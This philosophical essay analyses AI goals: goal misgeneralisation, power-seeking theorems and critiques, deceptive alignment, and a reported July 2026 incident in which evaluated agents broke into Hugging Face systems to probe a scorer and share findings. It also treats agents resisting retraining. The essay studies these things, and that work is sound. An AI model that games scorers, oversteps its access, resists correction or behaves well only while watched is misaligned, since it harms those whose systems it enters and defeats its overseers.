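Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown values, in which the model asks the user for the unknowns and then gives the answer. The sums differed, but each had exactly two unknowns. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It had picked up the one step that all ten examples shared, asking something before answering. The experiment involved no reward, and a pointless question is hardly an end, but the worry is that an agent trained on a goal could likewise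 come to value something that its training tasks all shared.

In *Absolute Zero*, a language model sets and solves its own programming problems. No individual answer matters, but every success involves passing an automatic check. If that training leaves the model with any lasting aim, the aim is more likely to be passing checks than solving any particular problem. The case for interchangeable goals therefore connects to the case for reward as a target, because the reward may be the main thing that enough different tasks share.

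Keeping control is a more complicated example. If every episode ends after a fixed number of steps regardless of what the arm does, training gives it no practice in avoiding interruption. But if the arm can sometimes delay the end of an episode and finish the job in the extra time, training will reward the delay whatever the target was. Engineers could counter this by adding goals that require the opposite, such as stopping halfway or handing the block to a person. However, they would have to anticipate each feature the training goals share, and some of these features are hard to remove. Competence is one, since it is hard to imagine a goal that an agent would achieve better by being incompetent.

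None of these experiments measures the protection directly. Langosco and colleagues varied where the coin and the cheese lay, but their agents received no code specifying what to pursue. To test the protection directly, the engineers would train several copies of the arm for the same number of episodes, one on a single target, another on ten and another on a thousand. They would then leave each arm running without a target and record where it put the blocks. They would also need to check whether the arms trained on more targets were more likely to try to finish a job after someone told them to stop.

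### A habit or a valued end?

One could object that none of these game-playing agents values anything, and that the CoinRun agent runs right because running right used to earn reward, much as someone who has moved house may drive to the old address. Shah and colleagues' definition is open to this objection because it requires only that an agent's behaviour look like the successful pursuit of some goal. They say explicitly that the agent needs neither an inner representation of the goal nor a desire for it.

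Langosco and colleagues use a somewhat stricter test. They ask whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule linking what the agent sees to what it does. In a simple grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and only 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers constructed these paths to test the method. Even on paths from trained agents, the method would show only that an agent is heading somewhere, which is also true of the driver on the way to the old address.

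The objection is correct about these agents. Under the four-condition definition, an outcome is a valued end only if it also counts in the agent's choices about its own future, and the CoinRun agent makes no such choices. Nor has anyone shown that it runs right because this gets it to the end of the level. The agent that collects useless keys is a little closer to the miser, but it does nothing comparable to a miser changing banks to protect his savings.

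A habit may be harmful, and it may turn into a desire. Mill distinguished will from desire, and thought that a person can keep willing something from habit after she has stopped desiring it. Sometimes she acts without noticing, and sometimes she acts against her own considered preference, like someone with a vice. But in a person of settled virtue, the habit carries out what she intends on reflection. Mill also thought that people can come to desire a thing only because they have got used to willing it.

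Something similar could happen in a machine more capable than the CoinRun agent. A language model that has picked up a tendency to finish tasks can also make plans, describe the tendency and foresee that a proposed change to its training would weaken it. If the tendency influenced the model's plans and its choices about training, it would begin to meet the conditions for a valued end in the thin sense, perhaps without further training aimed at that result. Engineers could investigate whether this has happened in a particular model by running a devaluation test on finished tasks, then offering the model a choice between training that would preserve the tendency and training that would remove it.

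## Which sense of goal matters for safety

A machine can do harm without valuing anything. A robot arm that practises moving blocks will knock a cup of hot tea off the table if the cup is in its way. Valued ends matter mainly because they affect what an agent does after its current task is over and how it responds to people who want to change it.

### Harm from practice alone

An agent that chooses its own practice goals may build skills that its designers didn't anticipate. On a simulated island built by Cloos and colleagues, agents found a way of throwing blocks that the designers hadn't known about. That was harmless, but a warehouse robot might learn in the same way to unlatch a safety gate, and engineers who tested only the skills they had planned for would miss it. The robot would still have the skill if they removed the goal sampler after training.

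Practice can also cause damage. A sampler that favours novelty could well select a smashed window as a goal. One island agent tested how far it could throw its ring, first gently and then harder, and lost it in the sea. The next hourly reset put the ring back, but a real robot on a beach would have no such reset.

After training, a goal-conditioned policy pursues whatever target its user supplies. A robot arm that can put any object anywhere can put a bottle of bleach among the soft drinks, and a policy that responds only to its current target has no reason to refuse.

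Finally, an agent pursuing a target within a single episode can do better by gathering resources and pushing others aside. Suppose the arm earns a point for each block it moves across a table, at ten seconds a block. A tray on a nearby shelf would cut this to three seconds a block, but takes thirty seconds to fetch. In a thirty-second episode the arm should ignore the tray, since fetching it would leave no time to move any blocks, and the arm can move three without it. In a one-minute episode it can move six blocks without the tray and ten with it. The tray is worth fetching in any episode longer than about 43 seconds.

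Taking the tray has the same effect on the score when somebody else is using it, because the score doesn't include the effect on that person. A policy trained for high scores in long episodes could therefore learn to take the tray from other people, even though it values the blocks no more than a first-aid trainee values her mannequin.

### What an enduring end adds

When the minute is up, the target expires and the arm no longer needs the tray. If the arm instead valued having blocks on the far side of the table, it would still need the tray tomorrow. It would also have a reason to resist engineers who planned to retrain it for other work.

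Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the example of an agent that produces paper clips to make the same point as the finality argument: an agent that lets someone change its goal is less likely to achieve the original goal. A practice goal gives an agent no such reason to resist having its goal changed once the episode is over.

An enduring end could also lead an agent to behave well only while people are watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this might happen. An agent acquires a broad goal that its developers don't want. During training it expects them to penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well and earns high reward. The reward strengthens whatever produced the good behaviour, including the unwanted goal. After training, the agent notices that its circumstances have changed and pursues the goal more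 directly. The paper also suggests that such agents could gain enough power to threaten humanity, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

An agent has reason to bide its time through months of training only if it wants something after the episode ends. An agent pursuing only its present target could still have a reason to hide what it is doing from whoever scores the current attempt.

### Does power help with most goals?

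The best-known argument that capable machines would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals. Staying switched on is the standard example, since a robot that has been destroyed can't fetch coffee or make paper clips. Parts of the argument require much less than valued ends, but it sounds as if it applied only to agents that have them, because writers on the subject usually speak of an agent's "final goals", meaning its final ends.

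Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. *Goal realisation*: some things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

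The first claim is about goals, and it makes no difference whether anybody values them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a mathematical form. They describe a world as a set of states, with a reward for each state and actions that lead from one to another. The power an agent has in a state is its ability to achieve a range of goals from there, which they measure by averaging over many possible assignments of rewards:

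POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state for good, so its power is the average of one random number, or 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, or 2/3. Whatever the agent wants, its power grows with the number of states it can choose from, reaching 10/11 with ten.

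Turner and his colleagues prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates what "most" means here with a simplified version of Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four. Someone who knew nothing about Pac-Man's preferences, and thought all six equally likely, should put the odds at two to one that he will avoid the ghost.

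The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is zero, only the next reward counts, and the preference for the side with more options disappears in Turner and colleagues' main example. The arm's interest in the tray also disappears when the episode is short.

### Will agents pursue it?

Real systems rarely have an optimal policy, but Turner and Tadepalli show that a similar tendency can arise without one. The tendency depends instead on the agent being retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. If each setting that sends Pac-Man to his death has two rearrangements of its own that keep him alive, then at least twice as many settings keep him alive as kill him.

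One example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. It satisfies the retargetability condition though it isn't maximising anything. A Pac-Man agent that walks into the ghost on every setting isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't cover it.

A goal-conditioned policy is retargetable by design, because its goal code can be changed. Practising on interchangeable targets may stop an agent from getting attached to any one of them, but it also produces the flexibility that these results are about. An arm that will push, lift or stack on request must be switched on to do any of them. It would therefore have the same reason to avoid being switched off in every episode, though that reason would last only until the episode ended.

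The arm can have a reason in this sense without acting on it, perhaps because it has never had a chance to affect the switch and so has learned nothing about it. A trained agent may also be pursuing something other than its reward, as the CoinRun agent was. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this possibility in a footnote. The prediction in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise applies only insofar as learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on.

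*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to extend the results to trained agents in new situations. Many reward functions would fit an agent's training equally well and differ only on states it has not yet seen. Swapping the rewards of two such states does not change how well a reward function fits the training. But if one is shutdown, which the agent can enter only once, and the other is a state it can keep returning to, the agent can collect the second state's reward repeatedly. The argument requires a high enough discount factor γ, so it applies to agents trained to value rewards far in the future.

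All of this requires an agent to choose its actions by their results and to have enough time for an indirect route to work, but it doesn't require the agent to have an end that outlasts its task.

### How far would they go?

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but says it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that power is useful therefore doesn't show that agents will pursue it, let alone at everyone else's expense.

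This is a good reply on behalf of agents that have other values. An arm with only a current target isn't in Thorstad's position, because nothing in it counts against snatching the tray. His example suggests that valued ends can be a protection as well as a danger. A medic who needs a stretcher won't tip another patient off one to get it, because her values restrain her. Engineers who built a machine with no values would have to supply that restraint from outside.

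Thorstad expects capable systems to have some of this restraint, because language models show a good deal of moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered no and explained why. But a model can give such an explanation without being guided by it when it has a task to finish.

Thorstad's criticisms of Turner's theorems are more technical. One is that they concern the wrong thing, because "power" in the theorems means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever these are, and an agent could seek that in order to help humanity or to drink green tea. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might *reduce* an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer people to interact with.

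In another objection, engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger is easy to fix by telling machines about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

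Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values tells us much about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. One can write down a shuffled version of his values that ranks robbing her above helping her, but he could not easily have ended up with those values, given how people acquire them. Training doesn't set an AI's values at random either.

These last two objections are strong against predictions about agents whose ends nobody knows. They are weaker against a goal-conditioned policy, because its targets change from one episode to the next and its engineers know what they are. There are no blocks in Dreamland, so an arm told to put a block on a shelf would fail there, just as it would if it were unplugged. We can tell this from the target, without counting any states. The point about green tea still holds, since an arm that has reason to stay switched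 on until it has shelved a block is still far from disempowering humanity.

Tarsney defends a modest version of the convergence thesis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most ends, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know what it wants. For example, a year's salary and a year's leave each open up possibilities that the other doesn't. He argues that the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

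An agent that spends a minute at a table of blocks has no such chance. An agent that pursued the same end for years, while its abilities grew, would be more likely to get one. The catastrophic claim therefore depends most on enduring ends, although a single assigned task might be enough if it was ambitious and the agent had plenty of time and access. Resisting retraining and behaving well to gain a later opportunity depend more directly on enduring ends.

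### Was an assigned target enough?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' reasoning, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. This was the primary motive of about 60 agents in a sample of 100, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an AI system to sort the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully.

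An assigned target explains much of this. A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so they could pass only through the scorer. An agent in that position could take an interest in the scorer without having any goal beyond its present task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

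However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, and 21 of the 100 mentioned helping their peers or the group among their reasons. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would not take that risk. Some of them seem to have believed that they had little chance of passing anyway, so they had little to lose, but they still needed some motive to help.

The agents might have learned a habit of cooperation in training, or they might have been acting out the kind of teamwork common in human stories. They might also have valued their peers' success, at least for those few days. Before calling that success a valued end, we would want to know whether it still mattered to the agents in other settings and whether they would protect it from retraining. The investigation covered neither question, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope.

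The case also weakens Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding, because it is a clear example of capable systems knowingly doing something out of bounds. METR reports that the agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that this very rarely held them back. Thorstad could fairly answer that the break-in fell far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

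### Two ways to misjudge an agent

Someone who mistakes practice goals for valued ends will overestimate an agent's independence. A manager who hears that the new warehouse robot "sets its own goals" may worry about its ambitions, when the problem is an easily fixed goal sampler that selects broken crates more often because they are novel. The mistake can also shift blame from people to the robot. If the robot "decided" to practise next to the loading dock, people may forget to ask who wrote the sampler and who left the robot there.

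An agent can still do harm while pursuing a target it doesn't value. The trainee doesn't care about her mannequin, but a charged defibrillator left around the classroom would still be dangerous. The July agents did real damage, and most of their conduct makes sense as an attempt to pass one evaluation.

Each mistake also leads to the wrong remedy. Searching a block-moving arm for hidden loyalties won't stop it from taking someone's tray. Ending the episode will stop the arm, but it won't remove a valued end that an agent carries into the next episode.

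| Sense of "goal" | Risk | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice goal | The agent builds skills nobody listed | Island agents found a technique their designers had missed | Practise in a sealed environment, then look for unplanned skills |
| Practice goal | Exploration breaks things | An island agent threw its ring into the sea; the harm to real objects is an inference | Practise where losses can be undone, and leave dangerous goals out of the goal space |
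| Practice goal | The policy serves any user | Goal-conditioned policies act on whatever code they receive | Restrict the goals that users can supply |
| Practice goal | The agent takes resources or removes obstacles during an episode | Theorems by Turner and colleagues; much of the July 2026 incident | Limit time, access and permissions |
| Valued end | The agent resists correction | Mainly argument, such as Tarsney's paper-clip example | Check what training instilled, and test choices about retraining |
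| Valued end | The agent behaves well only while it expects penalties | Mainly argument, as in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Compare behaviour across settings, and trace it back to training |

### Letting agents explore safely

One way to make open-ended learning safer is to put agents in an environment where they can't hurt anyone, as Cloos and colleagues did with their island. The agents could not access the internet, one another's runs or the simulator's source code, and an agent that walked off the edge reappeared at the starting point. The researchers have released the island's software, Clawblox, which isolates each agent in its own sandbox and records what it does, so that others can build similar worlds and replay what happens in them.

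A playground protects its surroundings only while the agent stays inside. What the agent learned there, including things nobody meant it to learn, may be useful to it elsewhere. The island agents have an advantage over most robots here, because much of their skill is in notes that people can read and edit before moving the agents elsewhere. A world where every loss disappears within the hour may also teach carelessness, just as trainees who practise only on mannequins don't learn that a patient can wake up and push them away.

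Engineers can also narrow the range of goals. This is easy when the sampler chooses from a list, but harder when the system invents goals by recombining words. An agent that knows how to "pour water into the glass" and "put the plug into the socket" can set itself the goal of pouring water into the socket, though neither original goal was dangerous. With the kind of teaching that Sigaud and colleagues propose, a person could veto that goal. But approving a goal doesn't determine how the agent will reach it, and someone who approved "move the blocks" might never have thought about the tray.

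Limits on time and access restrict the means more directly. Fetching the tray won't help an arm that has only thirty seconds, and an arm that can't reach the shelf won't get the tray however long it has. But short, confined episodes don't suit long jobs, which are what many people want agents for. Some of the agents in the July evaluation ran for days.

Time limits can also fail when agents share information across runs. METR found that some agents passed their findings to others as their own runs were ending. A target can therefore persist after the episode in which it was set, even if no agent has an end that extends beyond its own run. Engineers who rely on short episodes need to control what is passed from one episode to another, including notes and messages.

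The most useful remedy for problems with valued ends is to find out which ends training has instilled. METR has proposed that independent researchers investigate the causes of serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

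Such an investigation might explain why some of the July agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. If a training run turned out to have rewarded agents for helping one another, engineers could train a new model without that reward and see whether its agents still made the same sacrifices.
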